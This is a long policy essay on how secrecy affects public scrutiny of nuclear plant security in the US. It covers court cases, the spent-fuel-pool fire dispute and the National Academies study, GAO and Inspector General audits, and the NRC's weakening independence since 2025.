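German courts took nearly the opposite approach to a similar problem. In 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a store for casks of used fuel at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. A neighbour sued, arguing among other things that the store was not properly protected against terrorists. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court held that people living nearby could bring such a claim, and sent the case back.

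The licensing office withheld part of its evidence on protection from the court because it was secret. In June 2013 the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig annulled the store's licence because the office had not adequately investigated and assessed two dangers, the crash of an Airbus A380 and an attack with modern armour-piercing weapons. In January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. The courts found that the office had failed to show that its assessment was adequate, and it could not rely on documents it refused to produce. They did not find that the store was unsafe. The casks stayed there under a state government order because there was nowhere else to take them.

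The difference is which side secrecy puts at a disadvantage. At Diablo Canyon the judges accepted the staff's assurance about evidence that the other side could not see, and the licence stood, whereas at Brunsbüttel the secret evidence did not help the regulator in court. The German approach gives an agency a strong reason to find some way of showing judges what it knows, without revealing anything about the defences to the public. However, a court may annul a sound licence because the proof is too dangerous to hand over.

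### Seven County and the new hearing rules

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental challenges harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The justices held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of increased oil drilling and refining, because those were separate projects. They also told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of environmental studies.

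The case weakens the 2006 decision, although it did not overrule it and had nothing to do with terrorism. The Ninth Circuit had treated the NRC's refusal as mainly a question of law and reviewed it without much deference. A court today would be more inclined to let the agency decide how far its review should extend, and the NRC could argue that an attack, like an oil well, is somebody else's doing. An opponent could answer that the radiation would come from the casks the NRC had licensed, not from a separate project. That distinction is fair and would probably matter more for a new site than for the renewal of an old one.

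In rejecting the NRC's third reason in 2006, the judges relied partly on the Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations, which covered how agencies should handle unlikely disasters. The council rescinded those regulations in 2025.

The NRC has been changing its hearings at the same time. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026), in force since May 15, gives the agency more freedom in how it conducts the hearings that the law requires for some licences even when nobody objects. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (NRC, 2026), proposed on March 3, matters more to an intervenor because it covers hearings that somebody has requested. According to a press release of the same day (NRC, 2026), President Trump's order gives the agency at most 12 to 18 months to complete licensing actions, and hearings have historically run well past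 that. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gave November 23, 2026 as the planned date for the final version, and the hearing rules that the NRC published on November 3 appear to be that version.

The NRC said it wanted to make hearings faster and less burdensome while keeping them fair to all parties. Short schedules are harder on intervenors who need protected information than on those who don't. Before an intervenor's expert can read any Safeguards Information, the expert has to show a need to know, give fingerprints, wait for a background check and perhaps win an argument before the presiding officer. The licensee's people already have access and can spend that time preparing their case.

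## The dispute over spent fuel pools and the classified Academies study

Mothers for Peace wanted the NRC to study a fire in a storage cask at Diablo Canyon. Experts have argued more about fires in the pools of water where plants keep spent fuel for its first years out of the reactor. In *Reducing the Hazards from Stored Spent Power-Reactor Fuel in the United States*, Alvarez, Beyea and colleagues (2003) warned that a pool fire could contaminate more land than the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The NRC rejected the warning, based partly on analyses it would not publish. Congress then sent the question to a committee that could read classified material.

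### Why used fuel needs cooling

Used fuel keeps producing heat because the atoms left over from fission are still decaying. Five minutes after a reactor shuts down, each tonne of fuel gives off about 800 kilowatts. This falls to about 100 kilowatts after several days and to 2 or 3 kilowatts after five years, roughly the power of an electric kettle.

The water in a pool carries away the spent fuel's heat and shields workers from radiation. If the cooling pumps stop, the water warms and slowly boils off. If the newest fuel had been out of the reactor for a year, workers would have more than ten days before the water fell close to the top of the fuel. They might have only a day if the plant had just unloaded a whole core, but even that is normally long enough to add water.

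A sudden loss of water is more dangerous because only air then cools the fuel. Engineers designed American pools for much less fuel than they now hold, and plants packed them more tightly when they had nowhere else to send the fuel. Each bundle stands in a metal box that absorbs neutrons to prevent a chain reaction, but air does not circulate well through these crowded boxes. Fuel that has recently left a reactor could get so hot that its cladding, the zirconium alloy tubing around it, catches fire. The fire might spread to older fuel and release caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and gives off penetrating radiation from the ground where it settles.

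A dry cask is a heavy container that holds about ten tonnes of fuel. Air cools it without pumps, and it has no water to lose. Fuel usually has to spend about five years in a pool before it is cool enough for a cask, so every operating plant needs a pool.

### The 2003 paper

The paper's eight authors included the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, Allison Macfarlane of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Edwin Lyman, who later criticized the NRC's 2026 security proposal. They relied mostly on 1998 data for the amount of fuel in each pool, which the NRC had stopped displaying on its website after September 11, 2001.

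A typical pool held about 400 tonnes of fuel, five times as much as a reactor core. The paper calculated that this fuel contained 35 megacuries of caesium-137 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). It assumed, as an earlier NRC study had, that between 10 and 100 percent of the caesium would escape in a fire, and used the NRC's own computer code to estimate where it would land.

| Release | Caesium-137 released (megacuries) | Land contaminated above 100 curies per km² |
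|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 2 | About 700 km² |
| Pool fire, 10% escapes | 3.5 | 3,500 km² |
| Pool fire, all of it escapes | 35 | 45,000 km² |

At 100 curies per square kilometre, staying for ten years would raise a person's risk of dying from cancer by about one percentage point. The smaller pool fire would contaminate five times as much land as Chernobyl did, although it would release less than twice as much caesium. At Chernobyl, the fire carried much of the caesium high into the air, and over ten days the wind spread it thinly in almost every direction.

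Alvarez and colleagues proposed that all fuel that had been out of the reactor for more than five years be moved into casks within about a decade. This would cut the average amount of caesium in a pool to about a quarter, and the remaining fuel could be kept in open racks that air could cool. They estimated the cost at $3.5 billion to $7 billion, or 0.03 to 0.06 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated from the fuel. They acknowledged that air might not reach the fuel if the building collapsed on it, and that pools would still hold a good deal of caesium.

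"Reducing the Hazards from Stored Spent Power-Reactor Fuel in the United States" calculated how probable a fire would have to be to justify the cost of moving spent fuel from pools to dry casks, because nobody has a way to estimate the probability of an attack. If the move costs *C* and would prevent a fire that does damage *D*, the break-even probability is *C*/*D*. A cost of $5 billion and damage of $500 billion, for example, give 1 percent. The results, for a fire at any American pool over 30 years, were 0.7 percent if all the caesium escaped and about 5 percent if a tenth did. A 2001 study by the NRC's staff had implied a risk of 0.2 to 0.7 percent from accidents alone.

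### The NRC's four objections

In April 2003 the commissioners told their staff to write a critique of the paper and explain to the public how it differed from the NRC's own research. The authors asked the NRC to publish that research first. Ashok Thadani, who ran the NRC's research office, answered in August that outsiders normally reviewed such work before publication, but that in this case it was important to release some of the results sooner. He promised a review by people with security clearances, followed by an unclassified summary.

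NRC chairman Diaz (2003) sent the critique to the journal that had published the paper. *Response by the Authors to the NRC Review* (2003) replied to the critique.

The NRC first objected that the paper gave no basis for its probabilities. The authors answered that 0.7 and 5 percent were break-even points, not forecasts, and that the NRC had quoted them selectively. This is a fair answer. The NRC also wrote that new research, with classified results, showed that a crashing aircraft would have much more difficulty penetrating pool walls than earlier studies had assumed. The authors had written only that penetration "cannot be ruled out", and they noted that the NRC did not dispute this.

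Next, the NRC argued that the authors had overestimated the release. Its preliminary analyses indicated that fuel without water was easier to cool than it had thought, and that earlier estimates of the release were probably about ten times too high. The authors pointed out that a tenth of the 75 percent assumed in the NRC's 2001 study was 7.5 percent, close to the bottom of their own range. They guessed that the NRC was assuming a fire would not spread to older fuel, and wondered whether this was "classified wishful thinking".

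The NRC's third objection was to the damage estimates. The paper had cited a 1997 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the NRC, which put the cost of evacuation at $117 billion to $566 billion. The NRC now said the study assumed an extremely high population around the plant and so overstated the damage by a factor of five to ten. The authors replied that they had also made their own calculation with fewer people near the plant, and asked what population the NRC would use instead.

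Finally, the NRC said their cost estimate was too low by at least a factor of two and ignored the radiation doses to workers who would replace the racks. The authors answered that most plants would have to build dry storage anyway because their pools were filling up. They had also suggested removing only one in five fuel bundles, at about a quarter of the cost, but the NRC had not discussed this option.

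The NRC's corrections make a large difference if one applies them to the paper's break-even points:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of a fire in 30 years |
|---|---|
| All the caesium escapes | 0.7% |
| A tenth escapes | About 5% |
| A tenth escapes, and damage is 5 to 10 times lower | 25% to 50% |
| The same, and the move costs twice as much | 50% to 100% |

The first two rows are the authors' figures. The last two follow from the NRC's factors and are rough. They are probably too favourable to the NRC, because its complaint about population concerned the Brookhaven study and might not fully apply to the authors' calculation.

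In the table, only the step from the first row to the second relied on secrets, namely the unpublished analyses of fires. The later steps depended on how many people live near nuclear plants and what casks cost, and the NRC could have published its figures for both. Alvarez and colleagues made roughly this complaint. They accepted that the weaknesses of particular plants should be secret, and found it odd that the NRC criticized them for not studying particular plants.

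But the step that did rely on unpublished work matters a great deal. If nearly all the caesium would escape, the risk of an accident might by itself justify the casks. If only a tenth would escape, the casks are justified only if the possibility of attack adds more than four percentage points to the risk over 30 years, and nobody can say whether it does.

### Congress asks for a referee

In late 2003 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to pay for a study by the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science. Congress wanted a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public. The public version is the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006). (The National Research Council is the Academies' working arm and is unrelated to the NRC.)

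Louis Lanzerotti, of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, chaired the committee. Its members included a retired NRC official, a retired General Electric nuclear engineer and several university engineers. According to the National Research Council, the outside reviewers of the draft included von Hippel, Macfarlane and Richard Meserve, who had chaired the NRC in 2001. Both sides of the 2003 dispute therefore had a chance to object, although the Academies did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

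The committee heard classified evidence in closed sessions and held open sessions for independent analysts and the public. The National Research Council reports that the committee found some information "difficult and in some cases impossible" to obtain, citing the design basis threat as an example. The commissioners accepted in January 2005 that the members needed more information, and the staff supplied it on February 18, seven months after the committee delivered its classified report.

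### Nine months of negotiation

The committee briefed Congress and the agencies on the classified report on July 15, 2004, then met four more times between August and January to write a public version. The NRC objected to the drafts. On March 14, 2005, Diaz wrote to six congressional committee and subcommittee chairmen that what the Academies had submitted was "inappropriate for public release".

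An unclassified report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) accompanied his letter and answered the committee's findings one by one. Anyone could now read the NRC's criticism of the study, but the study itself was still restricted to the government and the Academies. The NRC replied publicly to Finding 3B that a zirconium fire causing a large release was extremely unlikely, but it moved the finding itself to a secret attachment.

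Diaz also misdescribed one finding. He cited the committee's view that moving fuel to casks earlier "would be prudent" as an example of advice without a sound technical basis. According to the full text quoted in the NRC's own report, the committee found only that, depending on the results of further studies, the NRC *might* decide that earlier transfers would be prudent at *some* plants. Readers could catch this error only because the NRC had printed the finding instead of withholding it, as it did with 3B.

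The director of the Academies' study called the NRC's comments "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Academies published their version on April 6. Congresswoman Nita Lowey's office (2005) blamed the NRC's objections for the delay.

The National Research Council states that the public version contains every finding and recommendation in the classified one, some of them slightly reworded, but omits details that might help terrorists. In May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Representative Markey that the public version also kept the "vast majority" of the information in the version sent to the Commission for review. The Commission presumably meant this to show that it had not censored the study. But if so little had to be removed, it is hard to see why the public had to wait nearly nine months.

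### What the committee found

Both sides could cite the National Academies committee. In its *Summary for Congress*, the committee judged that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, that a spreading cladding fire could release large amounts of radioactive material, and that casks had inherent security advantages for older fuel. These judgments supported Alvarez and his colleagues.

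But the committee did not recommend moving the fuel. Congress had not asked it to decide that, and the members wrote that any decision would first require more engineering analysis and a study of costs and benefits. They also agreed with the NRC that terrorists would find it hard to steal enough fuel for a dirty bomb. They criticized the NRC's heat calculations as simplistic and overly conservative, meaning that the results probably overstated the danger. That criticism helped the NRC's case, but the agency rejected it.

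The committee and the NRC disagreed more deeply over which attacks to study. The committee looked at "maximum credible scenarios", the physically realistic attacks of each kind that would do the most harm. The NRC preferred scenarios based on past attacks or on its own judgement of what terrorists could do, and thought the committee's approach would waste effort and confuse the public. This objection resembles the NRC's argument against worst-case analysis in the Utah storage case. The committee's method is useful for judging how bad an attack could be, but it can't show how much to spend on prevention because it leaves out how likely the attack is.

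In 2003, the NRC used unfinished analyses to tell the public that the paper's main proposal was not "at all justified". The committee saw more than the public could, and its most damaging finding for the NRC was that some of the necessary work was still missing and that the NRC needed to do it "urgently". The NRC agreed that the consequences of an attack on a pool needed further analysis, but thought the committee was asking for more than was necessary.

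The two sides disagreed much less about cheap precautions. The committee thought plants could make a fire less likely by rearranging the fuel so that hot bundles do not sit together, and by installing water sprays. The NRC had already advised plants in July 2004 to consider measures for their pools. In February 2005 it sent them more specific guidance and gave them until the end of August to carry out any appropriate measures.

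### How secrecy affected the engineering

The committee also found that secrecy was slowing efforts to fix possible weaknesses. In the National Research Council's most detailed example, Sandia National Laboratories was studying aircraft crashes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) while EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, studied them for plant owners. Classification rules prevented EPRI from using Sandia's test results to check its models. When EPRI finished its study, the NRC declared the work to be Safeguards Information, and some of the analysts lost access to their own results.

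Analysts at Entergy, which owns nuclear plants, had a similar problem. They were studying pools with much the same methods as Sandia but could not discuss their work with Sandia's analysts. Some NRC staff told the committee privately that they were frustrated that they could not share useful information with the industry.

This is fairly direct evidence on the last premise of the argument for secrecy, that withholding information hinders attackers at least as much as it weakens the defence. The people who could not get the information were engineers working on the repairs, not members of the public. The NRC responded that it was sponsoring clearances for three to five people at each reactor site and giving cask makers edited versions of its studies. These measures may have been enough, but they came more than three years after the attacks that prompted the work.

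The committee thought the NRC could tell the public in general terms what threats it was considering and what steps it was taking. When people had complained, NRC staff had told them they had no "need to know".

Secrecy limited another Academies committee more severely. The committee studied the transport of used fuel and found no fundamental technical barrier to doing it safely, but it could not examine security because the information was restricted, according to Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Waste Transport Considered Safe; Challenges Remain* (2006). It usefully disclosed this gap instead of leaving the subject out, and it called for a separate, independent study.

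### After Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which again raised public questions about the safety of spent fuel pools. The NRC accepted some staff recommendations on spent fuel but did not require plants to move it out of pools faster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*. Plants had already been speeding up these transfers.

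The pools still remained crowded. *Improving Spent-Fuel Storage at Nuclear Reactors*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that argues for emptying them, gives a national total of about 65,000 tonnes of used fuel, roughly three-quarters of it in pools. The pools therefore held about 49,000 tonnes, slightly more than the 45,000 predicted for 2010 in the 2003 paper.

By this time the NRC had accumulated classified studies that its own staff could not easily search. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the NRC develop a way to locate them all. Macfarlane, whose paper the NRC had dismissed nine years earlier, was by then its chairman. In a reply to Congress, Macfarlane (2012) wrote that the agency was exploring an index that would contain only unclassified descriptions.

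Congress also asked the Academies for another study, this time of the Fukushima accident. Its second part, *Lessons learned from the Fukushima nuclear accident for improving safety and security*, covered plant security and spent fuel storage and re-examined earlier conclusions.

The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 could make the old argument about releases more important. If its dose limits took effect, a plant's compliance could depend on how much caesium would escape from a damaged pool.

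### What an outsider can reasonably conclude

In March 2005 a coalition of campaign groups inferred from the NRC's silence that pools were not as robust as the NRC claimed, according to NC WARN's *Coalition decries withholding of report damaging to nuclear industry groups* (2005). The inference is weak, because the NRC would probably also have withheld a detailed study of strong pools, which would still describe how someone might attack them.

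Secrecy is more telling when an agency releases some of its results and withholds others. In 2003 the NRC published reassuring conclusions before anyone outside had reviewed them and withheld the underlying analyses. In 2005 it published its comment on Finding 3B without the finding. This pattern was a reason to discount the NRC's reassurances somewhat, even without thinking any of them false. The 2003 paper described a similar bias in how the NRC treated evidence. It argued that the agency accepted studies that found no problem and redid the ones that found a problem. It quoted the NRC's inspector general, who had written in a case about a damaged reactor lid that the agency seemed to require "absolute proof of a safety problem".

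The committee's findings are better evidence than either side's statements, because the committee saw much of the secret material and its reviewers included critics and a former head of the NRC. After its report, an outsider could reasonably believe that a pool fire was physically possible, that the NRC had been overconfident in 2003, and that plants should take the cheap precautions. The report did not support concluding that the committee had endorsed the multibillion-dollar move to casks or cleared any particular plant. Because the committee found that a pool's weaknesses depend on its design, the neighbour of Alder Point would have learned little about the pool near her.

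Access to the secret studies would not have settled whether to buy the casks, either. Those studies dealt with what an attack would do to walls and fuel, but the committee found, and the NRC agreed, that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. Leaving the attack out of a cost-benefit calculation for that reason treats its probability as zero, which nobody in the dispute believed. Alvarez and colleagues wanted Congress to choose a figure for the NRC to use. Any figure would be partly arbitrary, but citizens could argue about it without a clearance. Outsiders have good reason to defer to people who have read the classified studies on how hot the fuel would get, but much less reason to defer to them on how much the country should spend to guard against an attack whose probability they do not know either.

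## Reviewers with secret access who report to the public

The Academies committee on spent fuel helped outsiders because its members read secret studies and then published a judgement. It was a cleared reviewer, meaning a person or body with permission to see the secrets who is expected to report a judgement to people without it. (The lawyers and experts whom the NRC clears for hearings are a different case, since they work for one party and can tell the public very little.)

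If a cleared reviewer reports on Alder Point, its neighbour has to trust the reviewer instead of the NRC, and she needs some way to tell whether the reviewer is more reliable.

### Five conditions

A cleared reviewer deserves trust to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Independence. The reviewer should have nothing to lose by delivering bad news. This fails if the NRC or the licensee chooses, pays or can dismiss the reviewer, or if the reviewer hopes to work for them later.
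2. Access. The reviewer should see what it asks for, not a selection. Partial access can be worse than none, because the reviewer's good name then vouches for things it never saw.
3. Competence. An accountant can check whether an inspection happened on time, but not whether a guard tower covers the ground in front of it.
4. Freedom to publish a verdict. The agency may remove details that would help an attacker, but it should not control the conclusion. Delay can do as much damage as a veto, as the nine months of argument over the spent fuel study suggest.
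5. Power to compel a response. Somebody has to answer the criticism. This fails when the agency ignores a recommendation, and also when it does something else and everyone agrees to call the matter closed.

Meeting one of these conditions can make it harder to meet another. The people who know most about defending reactors have usually worked for the industry or the NRC, and a reviewer that depends on an agency's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

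### What the auditors found in 2003

The president cannot dismiss the head of Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Representatives Dingell and Markey asked GAO how well the NRC was overseeing plant security. For *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), GAO's auditors read the NRC's reports on 80 exercise visits between 1991 and September 2001, each of which could include several mock attacks. They also examined the NRC's ordinary security inspections from January 2000 to September 2001. They did not assess whether any particular plant was secure.

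The NRC had given plants up to 12 months' notice of a visit, and many had used the time to add guards, barriers or training. The auditors compared the results:

| Defence during the visit | Visits | Visits in which guards lost at least one mock attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the security plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Guards thus lost at least once in 29 of the 80 visits (36%), which gives some support to the Union of Concerned Scientists' vague "high percentage". The attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers with rubber guns and no training in terrorist tactics. The auditors pointed out that some of these attackers had an interest in losing.

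The comparison is rough because the NRC's reports may have undercounted the visits with extra guards. They recorded 11, but an NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 visits had involved more guards than the plan called for, by an average of 80%. If he was right, at least seven of the 35 visits in the second row also had extra guards. Either way, a good result was weak evidence of how well a site was defended on an ordinary day, because a licensee could return to its usual defences afterwards and the NRC could only hold it to its plan.

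In ordinary inspections in 2000 and 2001, the NRC issued 72 "non-cited" security violations, which required no written reply from the plant, and no cited ones. One of the 72 concerned a guard who had slept on duty for more than half an hour. The NRC treated this as minor because nobody had attacked while he slept and inspectors had not caught any guard there asleep more than twice in the past year. Its public website rated the plant as "meeting security objectives" and did not mention the sleeping guard.

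The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the auditors that their draft report did not give an "appropriately balanced or very useful perspective". After publication, the NRC wrote to Markey that the report "misrepresents the current high level of security" at plants. Its main complaint was that the auditors had overlooked its work since September 11, 2001. The auditors answered that most of this work concerned the plants' defences, while their report was about the NRC's oversight, and that the NRC had suspended both its annual inspections and its exercises.

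GAO later marked all its recommendations as implemented. By then the NRC tested each plant every three years, used laser equipment to record hits, required trained attackers, and limited the defenders to the number in the security plan. It is uncertain how much of this GAO caused, because the NRC was already planning a three-year cycle when GAO wrote its report and had banned extra guards in November 2000. GAO also wanted inspectors to return and verify that every violation had been corrected, but the NRC agreed only to check a sample.

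### Who decided what the plants should fear

The auditors' next study, GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), examined how the NRC had settled on the design basis threat of April 2003, a question that outsiders can hardly investigate. The auditors compared successive drafts, read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had served at the time. They also asked intelligence and law enforcement officials whether they had information contradicting the NRC's reading of the evidence. None did, though several stressed how little anyone knew.

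In January 2003 the NRC's threat analysts sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and affected states. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons, and to the assumption that a violent employee might join the attack. It said defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year after that. The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons.

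They gave way on some points but kept both the threat of a violent employee and a weapon that they described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and let plants count employee screening as a protection against insiders. One of the weapons had been found in caches inside the United States, and the other had appeared in captured training videos. The document summarizing the commissioners' changes gave no reason for removing the weapons.

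NRC officials said that the analysts had changed their minds after studying the intelligence further. GAO replied that the intelligence had not changed, but concluded only that the process had created the opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it. Others made the finding sound stronger. Shapiro and Siegel cited it as showing that the NRC left weapons out because of their cost, and Brian told Congress that GAO had detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). Because GAO published its reasoning, readers can see that these versions go too far.

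The auditors also watched three exercise inspections at two sites. At one site, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three mock attacks and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had "shot" them first. In two of the attacks, guards left their outdoor posts once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat includes. They knew the secret number and assumed nobody else was coming, so they stopped covering the gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. Outsiders could not have discovered this drawback of a fixed standard.

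NRC inspectors stayed at the site until the licensee had installed more equipment, and they ordered a second test. The licensee passed that test six months after the first, and said it had spent $37 million on improvements in between. The public report does not name the plant, and the auditors put further details in a classified version.

The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations, but GAO eventually marked them as implemented too. Threat analysts now give managers their own assessment before a different branch of the NRC evaluates comments from the industry, which is a real improvement. The auditors had also asked for explicit, weighted criteria for deciding which attacks a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to resist. NRC officials had objected that this would limit the commissioners' discretion. GAO closed the recommendation after the 2007 rule, partly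 because the rule clarified that plants need not defend against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. That clarification covers the most extreme attacks but does not explain how the commissioners should weigh the cost of defending against a weapon that terrorists do use, so marking the recommendation as implemented seems generous.

### The Inspector General's audit of 2026

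The NRC's Office of the Inspector General opened in 1989. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2024 to March 2025 describes how auditors survey a programme, gather evidence, discuss a draft with managers and then track what the managers do about each recommendation. The office guards its independence in small matters too. When the NRC revised a directive on planning its offices' foreign travel around the agency's international goals, the office asked for an exemption because its job is to oversee the agency's programmes, not carry them out.

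Its position inside the agency still has drawbacks. If the auditors and managers cannot agree on how to fix a problem, the dispute can go to the NRC's chairman, who runs the agency under audit. The president appoints the inspector general and can remove him. Much of the office's work also has little to do with physical security, and in those six months it reported on topics including hiring, travel cards and financial statements.

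The most relevant recent review is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), sent to Michael King, the head of the agency's staff, on June 4. The office found that the guidance for cybersecurity inspections was unclear and that the NRC had not properly defined what it expected of people who must keep up their training qualifications. King's staff offered no formal comments and waived the closing meeting.

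These problems matter because most of the NRC's security findings for 2025 concerned cybersecurity. If inspectors work from unclear guidance, two of them may treat the same fault differently, which makes a change in the yearly total harder to interpret. Two months before the audit, the commissioners had cut these inspections from once every two years to once every three. They had also asked whether the NRC could, by 2029, take over work that contractors now do for it, and told the staff to look for gaps in expertise, according to Safford. The audit gives the public a reason to watch how the NRC responds, though the neighbour of Alder Point cannot learn anything from it about the computers there.

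### A refused inquiry and an invited one

In 2018 a committee of inquiry of the French National Assembly examined the safety and security of nuclear installations, and the government refused it access to defence secrets. The refusal was lawful, because French law lets such a committee demand documents but excludes secrets concerning national defence or state security. The committee had better witnesses than an ordinary citizen would, but much like a citizen, it was free to criticize and unable to check the operators' and officials' assurances against the evidence. It could at least make the refusal public, and so let French voters know that these elected representatives had not been able to check the defences for them.

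At a government's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends specialists from other countries to review how that government protects its nuclear sites and to recommend improvements. The specialists know the subject and can see protected information, but the government has to agree to what they examine and decides whether anyone else may read their report. Some governments publish a version without the sensitive parts, so their citizens can see what the specialists recommended and ask whether the regulator has done it.

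Published mission reports may give too favourable a picture, because a government that receives a bad report has less reason to publish it. A government could largely avoid this problem by promising, before the team arrives, to publish whatever version the team considers safe to release. Even then, people living near a plant the team did not visit would learn about the national system but very little about their own plant.

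### How the reviewers compare

Congressional committees have the most power, since they can hold hearings, cut budgets and change the law. The NRC has a set procedure for sending them sensitive documents. A single member has much less influence. Markey, for example, waited three years for a list of what the NRC had taken off its website. Committees also have few staff who understand plant security, and a member whose district has a reactor may be reluctant to criticize it.

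State officials do not answer to the NRC, and some can see Safeguards Information. But they cannot publish what they read and have no authority to set a different standard for the plant's guards.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Competence | Freedom to publish | Power to compel a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Strong towards the NRC, weaker towards local employers | Broad, on request | Depends on a few staff | Wide, except for protected details | Strong |
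| GAO | Strong | Broad, including live exercises | Good, with security specialists | Good, through a public version | Weak without Congress |
| NRC Inspector General | Fairly strong, but inside the agency | Broad within the NRC | Good on procedures | Good, except for protected details | Moderate |
| State officials | Strong towards the NRC | Partial | Varies | Poor | Weak |
| IAEA missions | Mixed, as guests of the government | What the host agrees to show | High | The host decides | None |

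These ratings are judgements, and a determined committee or a timid auditor could change them. No reviewer rates well on every measure. GAO comes closest because, although it has little power of its own, it works for Congress, which does. But it visits sites only occasionally. Its auditors watched exercises at two sites and toured four others, and they warned that their results could not be generalized to the rest of the country.

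### What a cleared critic may no longer say

Some critics of nuclear security would refuse a clearance if the NRC offered one. An outsider who thinks the standard is too low can argue for a specific number of attackers that plants should be prepared for. Seeing the real number would tell her whether she was right, but she couldn't say how far it falls short, and she might have to stop repeating her old estimate in case people took it as confirmation. The agency could also say that a well-known critic had reviewed its work.

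The 2006 audit mentions "one particular weapon" that would make the ballistic shielding at plants obsolete, but this restriction kept the auditors from naming it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the NRC sensibly ignored an exotic weapon or left guards behind armour that would not protect them.

The usual reply is that a bare verdict is still informative. How informative it is depends on the reviewer's habits. In an invented example, the neighbour initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder Point's defences are inadequate. A frank reviewer would criticize 70% of inadequate plants and, by mistake, 10% of adequate ones. A reluctant reviewer, who dislikes trouble, would criticize only 20% of inadequate plants and 2% of adequate ones.

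| Reviewer | Her suspicion after approval | Her suspicion after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8% | 64% |
| Reluctant | 17% | 71% |

The reluctant reviewer's approval barely changes her mind, because he approves nearly everything. His criticism should alarm her slightly more than the frank reviewer's would. If an agency picks friendly reviewers, their approval therefore gives the public little credible reassurance, even if the agency never interferes with what they write.

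A reader can use a verdict given without reasons only if she knows what kind of reviewer gave it, and that is hard to learn about a reviewer who never gives reasons. The auditors dealt with this by publishing much about the process. They could not name the weapons, but they gave the order of events, the industry's cost estimates and the NRC's explanation, which was enough for a reader to see why they were worried. This approach works best for faults in how an agency reached a decision. A reviewer who thinks the procedure was fine but the assumed number of attackers was too small has much less to show the public.

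### If the regulator becomes less independent

These reviewers mostly check the NRC, which checks the plants. GAO could write its 2003 report because NRC inspectors had spent ten years recording who won mock attacks on the plants. The arrangement depends on the NRC having no stake in what its inspectors find, and there have been more reasons to doubt its neutrality since 2025.

Congress set up the NRC as an independent agency under five commissioners. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant draft rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered a rewrite of the NRC's regulations, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Hanson said the president had acted without cause and contrary to law. The administration also wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050, so a commissioner who fears dismissal now has a reason to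 avoid findings that would slow the expansion.

*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN report, describes an internal NRC document that proposed cutting total inspection hours at operating plants by 40%. Former NRC chairman Allison Macfarlane told CNN that the agency's loss of independence was "an issue of national security" and compared it to Japan before Fukushima, where years of collusion between the government and the plant's owner included "self-inspections" that missed safety problems. NRC staff proposed cutting the yearly inspection time for mock attacks from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society. The commissioners also agreed to retire eight of the 11 security inspection procedures, including those on guard training and target set reviews, and to fold the most important parts into two new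 ones.

The NRC is also losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that "the very senior, most experienced folks" had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, FedScoop reported. The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more posts. Hiring was already slow. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that in fiscal year 2023 the agency took an average of 148 days to hire someone, against a federal standard of 80, and that a third of its staff could already retire. The remaining staff have a lot of work. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes one July 2026 proposal that is 553 pages long.

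However, inspectors based at each plant will still watch its daily security, and regional inspectors will sample guard training and access control, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Crowell was also able to criticize the cuts in public. Independence from the White House is different from independence from the industry. GAO's account of 2003 suggests that the NRC could appear too close to the industry long before Trump's orders. An elected president could in principle push the NRC towards stricter security, though Trump has told it to reduce burdens.

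The decision to let licensees run the mock attacks after 2028 involves both kinds of independence. Edwin Lyman of UCS said that the Nuclear Energy Institute had pushed for years to replace the NRC's tests with self-inspections, and that the change creates an "unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest". According to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, the NRC answered that these concerns will shrink considerably once the exercises are for training and are no longer graded pass or fail. A plant has less reason to rig a test it cannot fail, but such a test is also less useful to the people who live nearby.

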